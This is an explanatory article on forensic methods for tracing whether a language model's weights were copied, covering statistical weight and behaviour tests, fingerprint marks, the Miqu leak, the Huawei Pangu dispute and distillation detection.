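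The order of the units in one layer does not depend on the order in the next, so each layer provides separate evidence. The test combines the layers' p-values by adding up their natural logarithms and multiplying the sum by −2. Under the null hypothesis, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per layer, which gives a single p-value for the whole model.

Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs. For all 69 related pairs, the p-value was too small for the computer to store, below about 10^−307. When they compared Llama 2 with four unrelated models, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.88, which is what chance would produce. They also trained two models on the same data, starting from different random weights, and the test correctly found no relationship.

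One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. Training a 70-billion-weight model on that many tokens would take about 220,000 H100-hours, or $440,000 at $2 an hour. If the result holds for larger models, a thief could spend that much on ordinary training and still not hide where the weights came from.

#### When someone has rearranged the model

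The simple test assumes that nobody has deliberately reordered the units, and it needs two models with the same architecture. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a more robust version. It pairs up the models' units twice, once with each of two parts of a layer whose units must stay in the same order, and checks whether the pairings agree. Reordering the layer changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree.

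This version's results are not mathematically guaranteed to be true p-values, but on 141 unrelated model pairs they were spread out much as true p-values would be. For related pairs, the results were almost zero, even after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch. The test can also show which parts of a model came from another. Meta had reported that it made Llama 3.2-3B by cutting down Llama 3.1-8B, and the test identified which layers Meta had kept.

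*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) presents a different test that also gives p-values. The test starts with the table of numbers each model uses to represent words and pieces of words, and looks for a rotation or reordering that turns one model's table into the other's. In the paper's February 2026 version, the test detected every pair of related models in the public benchmark LeaFBench at a false-positive rate of 1%. Three older methods based on weights or internal activity detected 99.2%, 94.3% and 63.4% of them.

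A perfect score suggests more that the benchmark has become too easy than that the problem is solved. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some deliberate combinations of changes might still escape their test. They also note that nearly all the models people compare in practice, including those in the benchmark, have not been disguised in the more elaborate ways.

### What survives ordinary changes

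Many changes to a stolen model are not attempts to hide it. Whoever has it may fine-tune it for a particular job, prune it by removing parts, quantise it by rounding the weights to fewer bits, or merge it with another model.

A model's origin usually remains detectable after fine-tuning, although this depends on the fingerprinting method. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (October 2026) reports that similarity scores from two older weight-based fingerprints dropped clearly on some fine-tuned models. Scores from its own fingerprint stayed close to 1, a perfect match, on all of them.

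Pruning damages weight fingerprints more because it removes some of the weights they depend on. *AttnDiff* (2026) found that the same two older fingerprints failed after aggressive pruning. Its own method, which compares how models distribute attention across a text, gave similarity scores of at least 0.9879 for every pruned model. These scores aren't probabilities, and an investigator also needs to know how high unrelated models score.

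Quantisation seems to do less damage. In tests reported in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, scores for two fingerprints based on a model's internal activity remained fairly high afterwards. Merging is a bigger problem because the merged model contains weights from several parents. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes weight fingerprints as typically weak after merging unless their designers specifically allowed for it.

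An investigator should choose a test that suits the suspected change, and preferably run two that rely on different features. If a model seems to have been pruned, the lack of a weight-fingerprint match isn't good evidence that it wasn't copied.

### Comparing the answers

If the suspect model is available only as a service, the investigator can measure how often it gives the same answers as the missing model. Some agreement is normal, because most models complete "To be or not to" the same way. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) accounts for this by using prompts with no obvious continuation and by also comparing the suspect with unrelated "control" models.

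They send each model the same random prompts and record only the next token it produces. For each comparison, the similarity is:

similarity = prompts on which both models give the same token ÷ all prompts

For each control model, the null hypothesis is that the suspect is no more similar to the missing model than to that control. A z-test comparing two proportions gives a p-value for each control. The suspect counts as a match only if the test rejects the null hypothesis for every control.

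Suppose the suspect agrees with the missing model on 420 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 350. The difference is 3.2 standard errors, and the p-value is about 0.0006. With 100 prompts and the same percentages, the difference is one standard error and the p-value is about 0.15, so the investigator couldn't rule out chance.

Using more controls raises the chance of getting a low p-value by luck. To correct for this, the method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of controls, then relaxes the limit step by step until it compares the largest with 0.05. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.005. The correction keeps the chance of a false match due to random prompts at or below 5%.

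Nikolić and colleagues tested whether the method could identify each model's parent from a list, using over 600 models in two groups. In the results below, precision is the share of declared matches that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models that the method found.

| Prompts | Precision, models of 1 to 4 billion parameters | Recall, same group | Precision, models below 1 billion | Recall, same group |
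|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

More prompts improved recall but lowered precision, because a larger sample also picks up weak similarities with innocent causes, such as two developers using much the same training data. The statistics can show that a similarity is real, but not that copying caused it.

The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, many of which had specialised uses. If the missing model writes code, an investigator who uses only general chatbots as controls will find suspicious similarities even in unrelated coding models.

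#### Shared wrong answers

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), published in July, describes what is probably the strongest test so far based on a model's answers. The test uses multiple-choice questions that the missing model gets wrong, because shared mistakes can suggest copying, as when two pupils make the same odd errors.

The owner starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keeps 40. For each one, the missing model must confidently give the same wrong answer whatever order the options are in, and an unrelated model should rarely give that answer. The investigator then puts each question to the suspect model four times, reordering the options each time, and counts how often it gives the missing model's wrong answer. The test takes only 160 queries. The owner needs the missing model's internal scores to choose the questions, but the investigator needs only the suspect model's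 text output.

In one example, the researchers chose 40 questions for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. A version of that model trained to follow instructions matched the original's answers on 39 of them. A separately trained Qwen model matched on ten, about as many as expected from random guessing among four options.

Zhang and colleagues compared 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs, which included fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled models. In another test, they varied the instructions, the settings and how the models received their questions, and Stemma detected 93.5% of the related pairs.

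They also retested the method of Nikolić and colleagues, which detected only 19.4% of related pairs at the same false-positive rate. Much of the difference came from prompt format. The missing model often received plain text, while the suspect received it wrapped in a chat format. When every model received plain text, Nikolić's method was slightly better than Stemma at ranking related pairs above unrelated ones. Stemma still did better at the strict threshold, with 89.8% against 81.6% for the best older method. An investigator using somebody else's chat service usually can't choose the format, so Stemma's better performance when formats differ is a practical advantage.

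The evidence still has limits. The benchmark contained 672 unrelated pairs, so a 1% false-positive rate amounts to about seven pairs, too few to establish the rate precisely. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than a leading developer's best models have. Neither team tested its method against a company trying to avoid detection. Zhang and colleagues warn against basing an accusation on a score alone.

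### How many innocent models would match

Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms in a large search. If an investigator tests 1,000 unrelated models, the test will wrongly flag about ten. If the search also includes one real copy, and the test has an 87.8% chance of detecting it, a flagged model has only about an 8% chance of being the copy (0.878 ÷ 10.878).

A match makes it much more likely that a model was copied if there was already good reason to suspect it. If an access log and a former employee's account put the probability of copying at 50%, a match raises it to about 99%. The test is equally accurate with or without such prior evidence, so an investigator who reports a match should also say how many models they tested and why they chose this one.

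Lowering the false-positive rate to one in 100,000 would solve most of the problem, but a few hundred unrelated pairs of models are too few to verify such a rate. Even fingerprints taken directly from weights need more work on false positives. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a clear separation between related and unrelated models, but lists accidental matches in large collections as a subject for further study.

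The sensible approach is to shortlist models by testing their answers and then try to obtain the weights of those models. The p-values that Zhu and colleagues found are low enough that chance matches wouldn't be a problem even in a search of every model in the world.

### Watermarks and a separate mark for each recipient

A developer can train its model in advance to give a secret answer to a secret question, such as replying "cobalt heron" to a meaningless string of letters. If a suspect model gives the same reply, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The developer should deposit the question and answer with an auditor before any dispute, so that nobody can accuse it of finding a strange reply in the suspect model and then claiming to have planted it.

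*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most marked models kept their marks after fine-tuning on other data, and that the marks still worked after quantisation. Both are ordinary changes that aren't meant to defeat the mark. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, found that a host trying to defeat the marks could completely bypass ten recent schemes while keeping the model useful. So although finding a mark is good evidence of copying, failing to find one does little to rule copying out.

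Some developers instead watermark a model's text by having the server slightly favour certain words as it chooses them. This is not much use for tracing stolen weights, because a thief can run the model on their own server without that step.

A developer that shares its weights with several partners can give each copy a different set of marks. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes choosing each set at random. Suppose a developer creates 100 marks and puts each one into each partner's copy with a probability of one half. If a copy leaks, the developer tries the secret questions for all 100 marks and gives each partner a point for every working mark that was in its copy. The partner whose copy leaked scores about 50, and the others score about 25.

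Random assignment also helps if two partners work together. They might compare their copies and notice the marks that only one of them has, but about 25 marks would be in both. If only those 25 still worked, the two partners would each score 25 and the others about 12. The paper calculates that, for the kind of collusion it considers, each copy needs at least 500 marks on average.

Even a perfect match wouldn't show who took the file. If partner 3's copy leaks, the culprit might be one of the partner's employees, an intruder in its systems, or someone at the developer who had access to that copy. The marks contain no date, so the theft could have happened any time after the developer made the copy. They also don't show whether the file was sent over the internet or carried out on a hard drive. The developer can use the match to decide whose access and traffic logs to examine first.

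### The leaked Mistral model

In January 2024, a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu appeared on the internet forum 4chan. VentureBeat reported that users speculated it came from Mistral, a French AI developer, and that the company or one of its customers had leaked it. According to The Decoder, users' tests suggested that it performed about as well as Mistral's best open model or better.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed in a post on 31 January that the model was his company's. He blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" (reproduced in TechBriefly, 2024). The leaked file was a quantised and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2.

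Zhu and colleagues later compared Miqu with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The p-value was again too small to store, whereas two unrelated models of the same size gave 0.57 and 0.54. This independently confirms what Mensch said about the model's origin and shows that the method works on a real leak as well as on models with a documented history.

But the test does not show that Mistral trained Miqu, because any company could have started from Llama 2. Running the test on Miqu and Mistral's original model would not have proved the leak either. The test can't tell whether one model was derived from the other or both from a third, so every model derived from Llama 2 would match Mistral's original, including those of innocent competitors. Mistral would have needed evidence of what it had added to Llama 2, such as its watermark or an exact match with the quantised file it had sent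 out.

Mensch mentioned the watermark but did not say that it had identified the customer. Mistral may have identified the customer from the watermark, its delivery records or a confession. The public knows whose employee was responsible only because Mistral said so, and nobody outside the company can check how it reached that conclusion.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

The Pangu case is harder because the accused company denies copying. Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived the model from Qwen-2.5 14B, an open model from Alibaba. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. HonestAGI suggested that Huawei had built it by "upcycling", which means starting a mixture-of-experts model from an ordinary model's weights and training it further.

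*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares models using four sets of weights in each layer's attention mechanism, the part that relates words to one another. For each set, it measures how widely the weights vary in every layer, from first to last, and correlates the resulting curves for two models. Pangu and Qwen had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 across the four sets, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

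The paper also tested models known to be related. Alibaba had upcycled one of its own small models, and the new version's curves remained very similar to the original's, which supports the claim that the fingerprint can survive upcycling. Further evidence came from Huawei's published code, which TMTPost (2025) reported contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), the lab said it had not built the model by further training another company's model. It described Pangu Pro MoE as the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab explained the code by saying it had referred to other open-source code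 in line with the relevant standards.

That reasonably explains the copyright notice, since developers often reuse the software that runs a model, and a notice in the code doesn't show where the weights came from. It explains the correlation less well, because reusing code would not by itself give the weights the same pattern of spread.

The correlation is suggestive but weaker evidence than it looks. It rests on one number per layer for each set of weights, whereas Zhu and colleagues compare thousands of units per layer. The curves also tend to change smoothly from layer to layer, which makes high correlations more likely by chance. Unrelated models score up to about 0.7, and models within the Qwen family range from 0.4 to 0.9. Still, the method detected 99.2% of related pairs in Zhang and Goldstein's benchmark, so it would be wrong to dismiss it.

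The accuser is anonymous but, according to TMTPost, claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The Decoder reported that the analysis had disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained. South China Morning Post's *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* disclosed that Alibaba owns the newspaper. None of this affects the calculation, which anyone can repeat with the published weights.

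Several independent teams could better resolve the dispute by running tests that give p-values. Pangu and Qwen split text into tokens differently, but Zhang and Goldstein's test can compare the tokens the two models share. Huawei could also show an auditor its early checkpoints and training logs. If Pangu started from random weights, its first checkpoints should be nearly useless and should not resemble Qwen.

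Alibaba had published the Qwen weights for others to use, so proof that Huawei copied them wouldn't be proof of theft. The questions would be whether Huawei had followed the licence and told the truth about training the model from scratch.

### Distillation copies behaviour without copying weights

A "student" model distilled from a teacher's answers can learn the teacher's style, skills and even some of its mistakes, but it starts from its own weights. Zhu and colleagues treat such a pair as independent, and their test should find no relationship between the two, which is correct because nobody copied the teacher's weights.

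An investigator who can compare only models' answers can't conclude from a match that anybody took the weights. Stemma's benchmark counts distilled models as relatives, so a high score could mean that someone stole the weights or only that they trained a model on the original's answers. Zhang and Goldstein also cite research showing that models of different origin can give nearly identical answers to many open-ended questions.

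Unusual training data can make a behavioural match more specific. Zhang and Goldstein mention a reported case from 2024 in which people tested whether Llama3-V came from another model, MiniCPM, by asking it to read rare ancient Chinese inscriptions on bone. Very few models could read them correctly. Even so, a student model could learn the answers from its teacher model, or two developers could have obtained the same data.

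Researchers have also tried to identify the teacher. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) gives the student and several possible teachers the same inputs, scores how closely each teacher's outputs match the student's, and picks the teacher with the highest score. If the real teacher isn't among the candidates, the method will still pick one of them.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) also uses the student model as it was before distillation, so that an investigator can look at what changed and ignore similarities that were there from the start. But a company accused of distillation may never have published the earlier version. According to the paper, most leading models may already have learned from one another, which makes it difficult even to find clean examples for an experiment. A student might resemble a particular teacher because it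 learned from a third model that had learned from that teacher.

For this reason, a developer's own account records and prompt logs are usually better evidence of distillation than the student model. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have accused Chinese companies of distillation, can look for accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions and check who paid for those accounts. If the developer kept its answers and a court ordered the other company to hand over the student's training data, the developer could also search that data for the answers. Finding a few thousand of them word for word would be much stronger evidence than a similarity score.
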